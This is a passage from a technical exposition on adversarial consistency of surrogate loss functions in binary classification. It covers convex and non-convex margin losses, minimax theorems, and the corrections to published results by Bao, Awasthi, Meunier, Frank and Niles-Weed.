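The tie occurs only when the two classes balance. Suppose that 60% of the data is at −1 and 40% is at 1, again with ε = 1.2. If the adversary moves everything to 0, the label there is +1 with probability 0.4. The lowest adversarial hinge risk is C*(0.4) = 0.8, which the constant score −1 attains. Let M be the highest score in the left ball. Both balls contain 0, so the lowest score in the right ball is at most M. If M is positive, the hinge risk is at least 0.6(1 + M) + 0.4 max(1 − M, 0), which exceeds 1. So every score function whose hinge risk is within 0.2 of the minimum predicts −1 throughout the left ball, and its adversarial risk is at most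 0.4, the optimum.

The one-point and two-point counterexamples break different parts of the classical argument. A distribution with only one input is always minimisable, since its ball has no others to overlap. The convex loss fails there because near-minimal adversarial conditional risk at η = ½ does not guarantee a good label. In the two-point example, the four convex losses work at each input separately. If the worst loss at x = 1 is below φ(0), all the scores in the ball must be positive. But no score function achieves this at both inputs.

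### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The words "calibrated" and "consistent" can refer to three distinct requirements here:

- Classification calibration, defined earlier, concerns a single score at a single input, with no adversary.
- Adversarial calibration at radius ε requires that, at every x and for every η, near-minimal C_ε(x, η, f) forces a near-minimal adversarial error at x. The score function may vary within the ball, but only one input counts.
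- Adversarial consistency, also defined earlier, concerns the average over all inputs, for every distribution of the data.

Meunier and colleagues call a loss adversarially calibrated if, for every ξ > 0, x and η, there is a δ > 0 such that, for every f, an excess of at most δ in C_ε(x, η, f) implies an excess of at most ξ in the adversarial error at x. The loss is uniformly adversarially calibrated if, for each ξ, a single δ works for all x and η.

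Adversarial consistency implies adversarial calibration. Suppose all the data lie at one input x, with label +1 with probability η. The adversarial surrogate risk of f on this distribution is exactly C_ε(x, η, f), and the adversarial risk is the adversarial error at x. If a loss is consistent, then on every distribution, minimizing the surrogate risk also minimizes the adversarial risk. For distributions at a single input, this is the definition of adversarial calibration. So a loss that is not calibrated at even one input cannot be consistent. Meunier and colleagues used this argument to obtain the negative result for convex losses.

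Adversarial calibration implies classification calibration because it covers constant score functions. When the score is a constant α, the adversary cannot change the loss or the error, so the adversarial requirement reduces to the ordinary one.

Neither implication can be reversed without further argument. The logistic loss is classification-calibrated but not adversarially calibrated. For the other implication, a loss that is calibrated at every input has been shown to be consistent only on distributions with a single input, and minimisability may fail on all others. Awasthi and colleagues point out that Steinwart's general theory derives consistency from calibration only for distributions where minimisability holds. They also found calibrated losses that are inconsistent when the score functions must be linear.

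### Which losses are adversarially calibrated?

Meunier and colleagues answered this with two theorems. One gives a necessary condition:

If a continuous margin loss φ is adversarially calibrated at some radius ε > 0, then it is classification-calibrated and α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

The requirement on α = 0 is equivalent to C*(½) < φ(0). If this inequality fails, as it does for every convex loss, the one-point counterexample applies.

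The other theorem is a converse for losses that fall as the margin grows:

The loss φ is uniformly adversarially calibrated at every radius ε > 0 if it is continuous, non-increasing, strictly decreasing near 0 and classification-calibrated, and if α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

The proof treats ties separately. Suppose first that η is not ½ and that f has an adversarial conditional risk within δ of C*(η). At any point x′ of the ball, the ordinary conditional risk C(η, f(x′)) is at most C_ε(x, η, f), because each supremum is at least the value at x′. Since the minimum is C*(η) in both cases, f(x′) is also within δ of optimal. For small enough δ, classification calibration then gives f(x′) the correct sign. This holds at every point of the ball, so f predicts the better label throughout, and the adversarial error takes its lowest value, min(η, 1 − η). (The published proof uses the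 same δ for all η at this step. Very close to η = ½ that is not justified, because a wrong sign there hardly changes the ordinary error, but the argument for ties extends to these values.)

At η = ½, either label is optimal as long as the whole ball has the same one. Suppose there were score functions with adversarial conditional risk tending to C*(½) whose balls contained both a score αₙ ≤ 0 and a score βₙ ≥ 0. By the inequality just used, αₙ and βₙ would both have to become optimal for the ordinary conditional risk at a tie. Zero is not optimal, so along a subsequence αₙ would tend to a negative limit and βₙ to a positive one, possibly infinite. Because φ is non-increasing, the adversarial conditional risk is at least

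½φ(αₙ) + ½φ(−βₙ) = ½( φ(αₙ) − φ(βₙ) ) + ½φ(βₙ) + ½φ(−βₙ).

The last two terms add up to at least C*(½). The first term stays above some positive number, because φ is strictly decreasing near 0, and αₙ and βₙ stay on opposite sides of 0. The adversarial conditional risk therefore cannot tend to C*(½), which is a contradiction.

Comparing two losses shows what the condition achieves. When the two labels are equally likely, the logistic loss has its optimal score at 0, and a ball with scores 1/n and −1/n adds almost nothing to the risk for large n. The shifted sigmoid loss φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(α−1)), which is not convex, has φ(0) = 0.731, but its conditional risk for equally likely labels approaches ½ as the score goes to +∞ or −∞. Near-optimal scores are therefore either large and positive or large and negative. If a ball contains both kinds, the worst loss is close to 1 for each label, so the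 adversarial conditional risk is close to 1 instead of ½. Minimising this loss at a single input therefore prevents scores in its ball from having opposite signs.

### From adversarial calibration to adversarial consistency

Meunier and colleagues left open whether the losses that pass their test are also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed showed a year later that they are, provided the loss is also non-negative and tends to zero at large margins. For continuous, non-increasing losses of this kind, when the score function can be any measurable function, φ is adversarially consistent if and only if C*(½) < φ(0).

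This is the condition that adversarial calibration requires, and for these losses it implies classification calibration. Frank later proved that such a loss is consistent in ordinary classification exactly when C*(η) < φ(0) for all η other than ½. C* is concave and symmetric about ½, so it is largest there, and if C*(½) is below φ(0), all the other values are too. The adversarial criterion differs from the ordinary one only in that it also requires the inequality at η = ½, where both classes are equally likely.

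| Loss | Classification-calibrated | Adversarially calibrated | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | no | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | yes | no | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | yes | yes | yes |

The last two columns always agree for the losses that Frank and Niles-Weed consider, but the two-point example shows that a pointwise proof would still not have been enough. For the shifted sigmoid, too, both pointwise minima in that example are 0, while the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is ½. The excess over the pointwise minima therefore does not vanish along a minimising sequence, so the classical argument, which assumes that it vanishes, cannot be used.

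Frank and Niles-Weed instead recover an input-by-input formula for the data after an attack. An attack moves each input by at most ε, and where it moves the input may depend on the label. Let η*(x′) be the probability that an input moved to x′ has label +1. By a minimax theorem they proved earlier, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the largest value of E[C*(η*(x′))] that any attack can achieve. In the two-point example, moving both inputs to 0 gives η*(0) = ½, so the formula gives C*(½), which is φ(0) for a convex loss. Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog had proved the corresponding theorem for the adversarial risk, with min(η*, 1 − η*) in place of C*(η*), which gives ½ in the example.

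This formula restores part of the classical argument. A sequence that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk also minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the optimally attacked data, so if the loss is classification-calibrated, the ordinary error rate on those data approaches its minimum. Meunier and colleagues had already reached this conclusion for a family of sigmoid-like losses. But their result also covers the unshifted sigmoid, which is not adversarially consistent, so the conclusion does not guarantee adversarial consistency.

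The attack in this result is fixed in advance, and it may cause far fewer errors than the strongest attack on fₙ, as in the one-point example. To prove consistency, Frank and Niles-Weed had to show that this difference vanishes in the limit. They used C*(½) < φ(0) to keep the scores on the attacked data away from zero.

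## Is convexity itself the cause?

Convexity is enough to make a margin loss adversarially inconsistent, but some non-convex losses are inconsistent too. The counterexamples in the previous sections only need a score of zero to be optimal when both labels are equally likely. By the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed from the previous section, this is the only obstacle to consistency for non-negative, non-increasing, continuous losses that tend to zero at large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if C*(½) < φ(0), which means that the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is below φ(0) for some α. A convex loss can't meet this condition because, by the midpoint inequality, that average is always at least φ(0).

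| Loss | Convex | φ(0) | C*(½) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(1 − α, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−α)) | yes | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Exponential, e^(−α) | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | no | ½ | ½ | no |
| Ramp, min(1, max(0, (1 − α)/2)) | no | ½ | ½ | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | no | 0.731 | ½ | yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | no | 1 | ½ | yes |

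The ρ-margin loss has a parameter ρ > 0. It is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line between 0 and ρ, and is 0 from there on. (The theorem does not cover the squared loss, which fails by the one-point counterexample.)

### Non-convex losses that fail

The sigmoid and ramp losses fail because φ(α) + φ(−α) equals 1 for every α. Meunier and colleagues ruled out all losses of the form λ + ψ(α), where λ is a constant and ψ is an odd function, meaning that ψ(−α) = −ψ(α). The average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is then λ whatever the score, so at a tie every score is optimal, including zero. (Their paper prints the ramp loss as max(1 − α, 0) + max(1 + α, 0). That function is convex and has the same value at α and −α, so it must be a slip.)

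To see what goes wrong, put all the data at one input with equally likely labels, and let m and M be the lowest and highest scores in its ball. For the sigmoid and ramp losses φ(−M) = 1 − φ(M), so the adversarial surrogate risk is

½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) = ½ + ½(φ(m) − φ(M)).

This penalises a difference between the scores in the ball, but not their position on the real line. With scores of −0.01 and 0.01, the sigmoid risk is 0.5025, close to the minimum of ½, but the adversarial risk is 1.

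A non-convex loss can also fail, depending on where it is non-convex. The hinge loss capped at c, φ(α) = min(c, max(1 − α, 0)), is non-convex for every c > 0. If c is 2 or more, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is still at least 1 for every α, and φ(0) = 1, so the loss fails. If c is between 1 and 2, the average at α = 1 is c/2, which is less than 1, so the loss passes. A cap of 2 gives twice the ramp loss, and a cap of 1 gives the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1.

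More generally, a loss that never exceeds B passes if φ(0) is more than B/2. At a large score α, φ(α) is close to zero and φ(−α) is at most B, so their average is at most about B/2. This is why the shift matters for the sigmoid. Moving the curve right by 1 raises φ(0) from ½ to 0.731 but leaves the curve's limits at 0 and 1, so the loss passes. Moving it left by 1 lowers φ(0) to 0.269, which equals C*(½), so the loss fails.

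The loss does not have to be bounded, however. A loss that equals the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 for margins of −5 and above and grows without limit below −5 still passes, because φ(1) + φ(−1) = 1.

Meunier and colleagues conjectured that shifted odd losses, of the form λ + ψ(α − τ) with τ > 0 and ψ decreasing, are adversarially consistent. For these losses C*(½) = λ and φ(0) = λ − ψ(τ), which is larger because ψ(τ) is negative. The theorem therefore confirms the conjecture. The theorem also covers the ρ-margin loss. Their sufficient condition for adversarial calibration does not apply to this loss because it is flat to the left of zero.

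### Letting the adversary move first

The counterexamples prove that the condition is necessary. It is harder to prove that it is sufficient for every distribution, including those where the balls overlap and the inputs can't be analyzed one at a time. Frank and Niles-Weed prove sufficiency by reversing the order in which the learner and the adversary choose.

Normally the learner picks a classifier, and the adversary then moves the inputs, knowing the classifier. Suppose instead that the adversary must move first. Its moves turn the data distribution into a distribution Q, in which each input has moved at most ε and kept its label. Each class therefore stays within ε of its original distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The learner now faces ordinary classification on Q, and the lowest achievable error rate is the Bayes risk of Q.

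One inequality between the two versions of the game is immediate. For every score function f and every Q that the adversary can produce,

R_ε(f) ≥ error rate of f on Q ≥ Bayes risk of Q.

So the adversary cannot gain by committing first. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that it does not lose anything either:

The lowest adversarial risk equals the highest Bayes risk among all distributions Q that the adversary can produce.

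They also showed that an optimal classifier and an optimal Q both exist. Together these form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

An example with two normal distributions, which Frank analyses for general means, illustrates this. Let the two classes be equally frequent with standard deviation 2, the −1 class centred at −1 and the +1 class at 1, and let ε = 0.5. The adversary can shift each class by 0.5 towards the other, moving the centres to −0.5 and 0.5. The Bayes classifier for the shifted data predicts +1 above zero. Its error rate is 40.1% on the shifted data and 30.9% on the original data.

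If the adversary sees this same classifier before attacking, it can cause an error on any input labeled +1 at or below 0.5 and any input labeled −1 above −0.5. The adversarial risk is therefore again 40.1%. Since the adversarial risk of any classifier is at least the Bayes risk of any Q, no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than this one, and no Q has a higher Bayes risk than the shifted data.

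The proof of consistency uses the same equality for surrogate losses, which is the minimax theorem from the previous section. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves it without assuming that φ is convex. The paper also shows that the adversary has a best choice Q*, which maximizes the lowest ordinary surrogate risk.

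The attack that produces Q* is also a strongest possible attack against every score function that exactly minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may be why adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. Frank later proved that the same attacked distribution, Q*, is also a worst case for the classification error.

### Why a strict gap is enough

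Write R_φ(f; Q*) for the ordinary surrogate risk of f on the attacked data. By the equality for surrogate losses, its infimum is the same as the infimum of the adversarial surrogate risk. The excess adversarial surrogate risk of any f therefore splits into two parts:

R_φ,ε(f) − inf R_φ,ε = [ R_φ,ε(f) − R_φ(f; Q*) ] + [ R_φ(f; Q*) − inf R_φ( · ; Q*) ].

The first bracket measures how much less loss the fixed attack causes than the strongest attack on f. The second is the excess surrogate risk of f on the attacked data. Neither can be negative, so both tend to zero along a minimising sequence.

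The argument so far also works for the logistic loss. The next step uses the strict inequality C*(½) < φ(0) to bound the risk of scores close to zero. Since φ is continuous, we can choose β > 0 so that φ(β) is halfway between C*(½) and φ(0). For any score α between −β and β, both φ(α) and φ(−α) are at least φ(β), so the conditional risk is at least φ(β) whatever the label probabilities are. The lowest conditional risk at any input is at most C*(½), because C* is largest at ½. The conditional risk of a score between −β and β therefore exceeds the minimum by at least (φ(0) − C*(½))/2.

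For the shifted sigmoid, β is about 0.53 and half the gap is about 0.115. If the excess adversarial surrogate risk of f is 0.001, at most 0.9% of the attacked data can have scores between −0.53 and 0.53. For a convex loss, no such β exists, because zero is an optimal score at a tie.

The last step is to handle the jump of the error indicator at zero. Take an input x with label +1 that the fixed attack moves to x′. The attack misses a possible error at x if f(x′) is positive but f is zero or negative elsewhere in the ball. Except on a vanishing fraction of the data, f(x′) exceeds β whenever it is positive. The loss at x′ is then at most φ(β), while the largest loss in the ball is at least φ(0). Each such missed error therefore adds at least half of φ(0) − φ(β) to the attack's shortfall. Since the average shortfall tends to zero, so does the fraction of missed errors. The same argument works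 for the label −1.

The adversarial risk of the sequence therefore approaches its ordinary error rate on Q*. A loss with C*(½) < φ(0) is consistent in the ordinary sense, so this error rate tends to the Bayes risk of Q*. That Bayes risk is at most the lowest adversarial risk, so the sequence minimises the adversarial risk, which completes the proof.

### A rate of convergence

Frank and Niles-Weed's original proof only establishes the limit. The version above, with a fixed threshold β, follows Frank's later proof, which also gives a bound for every score function f:

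R_ε(f) − inf R_ε ≤ K · ( R_φ,ε(f) − inf R_φ,ε ), where K = (3 + √5)/2 ÷ (φ(0) − C*(½)).

The numerator is about 2.62. Placing φ(β) halfway would give 3. Frank gets a smaller number by placing it somewhat closer to φ(0), which balances the errors missed at scores above β against those missed at scores below it. For the shifted sigmoid, K is about 11.3, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial risk within about 0.11 of the optimum. K grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero, and for a convex loss the bound gives no guarantee.

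The formula gives K ≈ 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, but Frank and Niles-Weed had already shown, with a much shorter argument, that K = 1 is enough. The lowest conditional risk of this loss is min(η, 1 − η), the same as for the classification error, so by the two equalities for Q, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest adversarial risk. The ρ-margin loss is also never below the error indicator, so R_ε(f) ≤ R_φ,ε(f) for every f. Subtracting the common minimum from both sides gives the bound. Frank notes that the general constant may not be the best possible either.

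### What a passing loss gives up

No convex loss passes the test, but a loss that passes need not violate convexity near zero. For example, the hinge loss capped at 1.5 passes, and it is linear between −0.5 and 1.

Using a nonconvex loss gives up the main practical advantage of surrogate losses. Because a maximum of convex functions is convex, training a linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss remains a convex problem under attack. Standard algorithms can solve it, but the solution may have a high adversarial risk. With a consistent loss, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum also approaches the minimum adversarial risk, but a training algorithm may not find such a sequence.

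Even a single constant score can get stuck. Consider an input with η = 0.6 and the shifted sigmoid loss. The conditional risk tends to 0.4 as the score goes to +∞ and to 0.6 as it goes to −∞, with a peak in between at a score of about −0.44. Gradient descent that starts to the left of this peak moves towards −∞ and settles on the label −1, which is the wrong one. Under the logistic loss the conditional risk has a single minimum at a score of about 0.41, and gradient descent with a suitable step size finds it from any starting point. (For the shifted sigmoid the peak disappears when η is above about 0.88, so the trap affects only inputs with fairly noisy labels.)

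Every loss that passes has such a peak at a tie. The conditional risk at η = ½ is the same for α and −α, so if zero is not optimal, the optimal scores come in pairs, one on each side of zero, and the risk is higher at zero than at either of them. This property keeps near-optimal scores away from zero in the consistency proof. It also means that the conditional risk has two separate minima.

Flat stretches are another difficulty. The ρ-margin loss has slope zero at every negative margin, so an example that the classifier gets clearly wrong under attack contributes nothing to the gradient. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but a larger shift makes it flatter around zero:

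| Shift τ | Gap φ(0) − C*(½) | K | Slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 105 | −0.249 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 11.3 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 5.3 | −0.007 |

A small shift gives a weak guarantee, and a large one leaves almost no gradient at the scores near zero where training often starts.

Giving up convexity matters less for neural networks, because their training problem is non-convex in the weights whatever the loss. Flat stretches in the loss still slow gradient descent, though. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proposes smooth adversarial comp-sum losses for this setting, which also handle more than two classes. It proves bounds on the excess adversarial risk for these losses within a fixed family of score functions, and recommends minimising the losses together with a regularisation term.

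## Which definitions does the result rest on, and which published claims were corrected?

Some published statements about adversarial consistency appear to contradict each other. A few were errors that their authors later withdrew. Other conflicts arise because papers differ in how they treat a score of zero, how they define calibration and which score functions they allow. The negative result for convex losses still holds after the corrections, although one version of it, for restricted families of score functions, needs an extra assumption.

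### A score of exactly zero

The previous sections treat a score of zero as a prediction of −1. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, and later Awasthi and colleagues, counted an error whenever y f(x) ≤ 0. The two definitions differ only when the score is exactly zero, because y f(x) is then zero for either label and the second definition always counts an error.

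This matters because zero is an optimal score for every convex loss at a tie. Meunier and colleagues give an example with all the data at one tied input. Under the strict count, the function f = 0 has an error rate of 1 there, while the constant function 1 has an error rate of ½. No convex margin loss would then be consistent, even without an adversary, and the classical theorem would be false.

They therefore require the sign of zero to be fixed in advance, and use +1 as their example. Frank and Niles-Weed use −1. With either choice, the classification error is no longer a function of y f(x) alone, because a zero score is correct for only one of the two labels.

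The adversarial counterexample does not depend on this choice, because fₙ is never zero. For the data at a single tied input, the error rates are as follows, and the optimum is ½ throughout:

| How a zero score counts | f = 0, no adversary | f = 0, adversary | fₙ, no adversary | fₙ, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as label −1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| as label +1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| as an error for both labels | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

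Only the last column shows a failure that the adversary causes under every count.

Using the strict count still tends to lead to the right conclusion about whether a loss is adversarially consistent. The losses that Frank and Niles-Weed consider are adversarially consistent exactly when C*(½) < φ(0). Under the strict count, the same inequality determines whether these losses are consistent in ordinary classification. If C*(½) = φ(0), the function f = 0 fails at a tie. If C*(½) < φ(0), near-optimal scores stay away from zero for every η, so it doesn't matter how zero is counted. A proof that uses the strict count can therefore reach a true conclusion about adversarial consistency without using the adversary at all.

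### A proof that needs the strict count

Awasthi and colleagues consider a learner that must choose from a restricted family of score functions. They assume that the family contains the zero function and that, for every input, one member is positive throughout the surrounding ε-ball and another is negative throughout it. Under these assumptions, they prove that no convex, non-increasing loss, when maximised over the ε-ball, is adversarially calibrated within the family.

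The proof in their appendix does rely on f = 0 being wrong for both labels. Let m be the lowest and M the highest score in the ball around an input with equally likely labels. If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, the adversarial error is 1 whenever m ≤ 0 ≤ M. The zero function minimises the surrogate risk and has m = M = 0, so its error is 1. The proof gives no other function as a counterexample. If zero counts as −1 instead, f = 0 predicts −1 everywhere and its error is ½, which is optimal.

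The theorem itself also fails in this generality once the sign of zero is fixed. A counterexample is the family of three constant functions −1, 0 and 1, which meets all the assumptions. The adversary has no effect on constant functions, so their conditional risks under the hinge loss are 2η, 1 and 2(1 − η). When η > ½, the function 1 is the best choice, and the other two exceed its hinge risk by at least 2η − 1, which is also their excess error. The case η < ½ is similar, and at η = ½ all three err half the time. The hinge loss is therefore adversarially calibrated within this family.

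A modest extra assumption repairs the theorem, namely that the family contains a function g that is bounded and takes both signs on some ball, along with t·g for every t between 0 and 1. At a tie, the surrogate risk of t·g tends to φ(0) as t tends to 0, but its adversarial error remains 1.

Neural networks with one hidden layer meet this condition if their units compute max(w·x, 0) and only the size of the weights is bounded. Shrinking the output weights keeps a network in the family, and two units can represent a linear function, which takes both signs around an input where it is zero. So the conclusion Awasthi and colleagues draw for such networks holds under either count.

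### Two definitions of calibration

Bao and colleagues studied linear score functions f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1 and inputs have length at most 1. Over the ε-ball around x, the scores run from w·x − ε to w·x + ε, so the adversary can cause an error exactly when y w·x ≤ ε. Their surrogate is the plain margin loss φ(y f(x)), without a maximum over the ball. Omitting the maximum makes little difference for linear functions, because if φ is non-increasing, its maximum over the ball is φ(y w·x − ε), the same loss shifted by ε.

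Calibration compares the conditional risk of a score function at an input with the lowest conditional risk available. In Steinwart's general theory, the input x stays fixed, and the minimum is over the functions in the family:

inf over f of C(η, f(x)).

In their 2020 paper, Bao and colleagues took the minimum over inputs as well:

inf over f and x of C(η, f(x)).

If all measurable functions are allowed, the two minima are equal, since f(x) can be any real number at any x. But for linear functions with ‖w‖ = 1, the score at x lies between −‖x‖ and ‖x‖. The minimum over all inputs may require a score of 1, which these functions cannot attain at an input of length 0.5. No function is then near-minimal at that input, so the 2020 definition places no condition on the loss there.

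The ramp loss shifted by 0.2, φ(α) = min(1, max(0, (1.2 − α)/2)), passes the 2020 definition and fails the other. When both labels are equally likely, its conditional risk is 0.6 for all scores between −0.8 and 0.8, and it falls to 0.55 at scores of −1 and 1. Under the 2020 definition, a near-minimal risk is one close to 0.55, so the score must be near −1 or 1, where an adversary with ε = 0.1 cannot change the label.

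At an input of length 0.5, every available score has the same surrogate risk of 0.6. A weight vector perpendicular to the input gives a score of 0 and therefore minimizes the surrogate risk. But the adversary can then cause an error for both labels, while a weight vector parallel to the input has an error of only ½. The loss is therefore not calibrated by Steinwart's definition.

Awasthi and colleagues call the 2020 version pseudo-calibration. They show that, for a plain margin loss, it agrees with Steinwart's definition if the function family can produce every real score at every input. Linear functions with an unrestricted constant term can, but the family Bao and colleagues used cannot.

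### What the corrigendum changed

In 2021, Bao and colleagues published a corrigendum that adopts Steinwart's definition and reworks the results that depended on the old one. In the table, β is how far a loss is shifted to the right.

| | 2020 paper | 2021 corrigendum |
|---|---|---|
| Convex losses | none calibrated | none calibrated |
| Calibration implies consistency | for every distribution | only under further conditions on the distribution |
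| Test for bounded, non-increasing losses | φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(1) + φ(−1) | φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above ε and up to 1 |
| Calibrated shifts of the ramp loss | 0 < β < 2 | 1 − ε < β < 1 + ε |
| Calibrated shifts of the sigmoid loss | β > 0 | β > 0 |

The new test compares scores just inside the adversary's reach with every larger score, because the larger scores may be the only ones available at an input with a small norm. For ε = 0.1, it narrows the range of shifts for the ramp loss from (0, 2) to (0.9, 1.1).

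The test also needs a stronger assumption about the shape of the loss. In 2020, Bao and colleagues assumed that the conditional risk at η = ½ is quasiconcave in the score, meaning that between any two scores it never falls below the smaller of its values at those scores. Their proof of a lemma extending this property to all other η contained an error. The corrigendum gives a counterexample whose conditional risk has a single hump when η = ½. When η = 0.6, the loss's downward slope no longer cancels, and the conditional risk dips to the left of the hump. The revised version therefore assumes quasiconcavity for every η, which the ramp and sigmoid losses satisfy.

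The 2020 paper also quoted the classical theorem on convex losses with the strict count, which makes the theorem false at ties. The corrigendum assigns the label +1 to a zero score in the ordinary error count but keeps the adversarial count strict.

The theorem on convex losses keeps its wording but needed a new proof because, as Awasthi and colleagues had noted, failing the 2020 definition does not imply failing Steinwart's for this family. A short, direct proof works in two or more dimensions. It uses an input x longer than ε with equally likely labels, and a weight vector w perpendicular to x. The score at x is 0, so the surrogate risk is φ(0), the lowest value possible for a convex loss. The adversary can move the input along w to a score of ε or −ε, causing an error for either label. A weight vector parallel to x gives a score of ‖x‖, which is above ε, and an error of ½. Hence no convex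 loss is calibrated. Unlike the proof for general families, this one works however a zero score counts, because the scores in the ball lie on both sides of zero.

### The withdrawn claim about consistency

A larger error in the 2020 paper was the claim that a calibrated loss is consistent for linear models on every distribution. Bao and colleagues had taken this from Steinwart's theory, which requires both losses to be minimisable, meaning that a single model can come close to the pointwise minimum at every input. A linear model usually cannot do this, even without an adversary. For example, if the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the label +1, a weight vector of length 1 can score 1 on either input, but it can score no more than about 0.71 on both at once.

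Awasthi and colleagues refuted the claim by proving that no continuous margin loss is consistent for linear models of this kind, with or without the maximum over the ball. They also showed that a simulation had seemed to support the claim only because the optimal risk was miscalculated. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in the corrigendum and credited Awasthi and colleagues with the correction.

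A small example shows how a loss can be calibrated and still fail. Let ε = 0.1 and take the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, maximised over the ball. For a linear function with ‖w‖ = 1, this loss is 1 if y w·x ≤ 0.1 and 1.1 − y w·x otherwise. At a single input, a score α with |α| above 0.1 has the conditional risk

1 − p (|α| − 0.1),

where p is the probability of the label that α predicts. Smaller scores have a risk of 1. A near-minimal risk therefore forces the more likely label throughout the ball. (At inputs of length 0.1 or less, the adversary always succeeds, so every w is equally good.) The loss is calibrated.

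Now let 90% of the data be at (1, 0) and 10% at (−0.6, 0.8), all with label +1.

| Weight vector | Scores at the two inputs | Surrogate risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 and 0.28 | 0.532 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and −0.6 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

No weight vector has a surrogate risk below 0.19. The score at the point (−0.6, 0.8) is above 0.1 only if the first weight is below 0.74, and the loss at the point (1, 0) alone then adds more than 0.32 to the risk. Minimising the surrogate therefore leads to the weight vector (1, 0), which misclassifies a tenth of the data, although another linear classifier makes no errors even under attack.

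### "No continuous loss" and the losses that are consistent

Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that without assumptions on the distribution "no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting", but their theorem covers only linear score functions with a weight vector of length 1. Frank and Niles-Weed allow all measurable functions, and they proved that two continuous losses, the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid, are adversarially consistent. Both theorems are correct, since they cover different sets of score functions.

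On the two-input data above, the same ρ-margin loss is consistent if the functions are not restricted to linear ones. The constant function 1 has a surrogate risk of 0, and any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk tends to 0 also has an adversarial risk that tends to 0. Linear functions have a surrogate risk of at least 0.19, so no sequence of them is a minimising sequence in the sense of Frank and Niles-Weed, and their theorem does not apply to such sequences.

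Meunier and colleagues consider it premature to study consistency within restricted families under attack, because the link between calibration and consistency is unclear for such families even in ordinary classification. Awasthi and colleagues consider this kind of consistency more relevant than consistency over all measurable functions, because a learning algorithm always searches a restricted family. The example supports them on relevance, because a guarantee over all measurable functions did not protect a linear classifier on two noise-free inputs. But at least for linear models and without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss is consistent in this sense, so the property cannot help anyone choose between losses.

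## For which data distributions do convex losses still work?

In every counterexample so far, a worst-case attack leaves part of the data at points where both labels are equally likely. Frank proved that, for data with a density, such ties are the only reason a classically consistent convex loss can fail. Earlier work had found two simpler conditions that help convex losses. One requires the classes to be too far apart for the adversary to confuse, and the other limits the label noise.

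### Classes that the adversary cannot confuse

The easiest case is a distribution whose lowest adversarial risk is zero. Meunier and colleagues proved that every classification-calibrated margin loss, convex or not, is adversarially consistent for such a distribution.

The proof first shows that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is inf φ, the lowest value of the loss. It uses a score a with φ(a) close to inf φ, and a classifier with adversarial risk close to zero. The function f equals a where this classifier predicts +1 and −a where it predicts −1. For nearly all of the data, f then equals a times the label throughout the ball around the point, so the worst loss in the ball is φ(a).

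Calibration at η = 1 now supplies a number δ > 0 such that every score with the wrong sign has a loss of at least inf φ + δ. If the adversary can cause an error on an example, the worst loss in its ball exceeds inf φ by at least δ. No example has a worst loss below inf φ, so gains elsewhere cannot offset this excess. Therefore

R_ε(f) ≤ ( R_φ,ε(f) − inf R_φ,ε ) / δ.

For the four classical losses, δ equals φ(0), which gives the earlier bound for two points with disjoint balls. So if the logistic risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the adversarial risk is at most 0.0144.

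Frank gives an example with two uniform classes separated by a gap. Suppose the classes are equally frequent, with inputs labeled −1 uniform on [−1.2, −0.2] and inputs labeled +1 uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. For every ε up to 0.2, a threshold at 0 has zero adversarial risk, so convex losses work. They fail once ε exceeds 0.2, as shown below.

### Low label noise and linear models

Bao and colleagues added a positive result for convex losses in their corrigendum. It assumes Massart's noise condition, which keeps η away from ½:

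|2η(x) − 1| ≥ ξ for almost every input x, with some fixed ξ > 0.

In the linear setting of the previous section, where scores lie between −1 and 1 and the loss has no maximum over the ball, they show that under this condition

- the hinge loss, shifted to the right by any β ≥ 0, is calibrated for every ξ > 0;
- the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ > tanh(ε/2).

Suppose an input x has norm greater than ε and η above ½. Its possible scores range from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖, and the classifier labels the whole ε-ball around x as +1 only if the score at x exceeds ε.

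The shifted hinge loss is max(1 + β − α, 0). Scores never exceed 1, so the flat part of the loss never applies, and the conditional risk is 1 + β − (2η − 1)α, which is linear in α. For any η > ½, it is minimized at the largest available score, ‖x‖.

The conditional risk of the logistic loss falls only until the score reaches ln(η/(1 − η)) and then rises again. A near-minimal risk therefore guarantees a score above ε only if

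ln(η/(1 − η)) > ε, or equivalently 2η − 1 > (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

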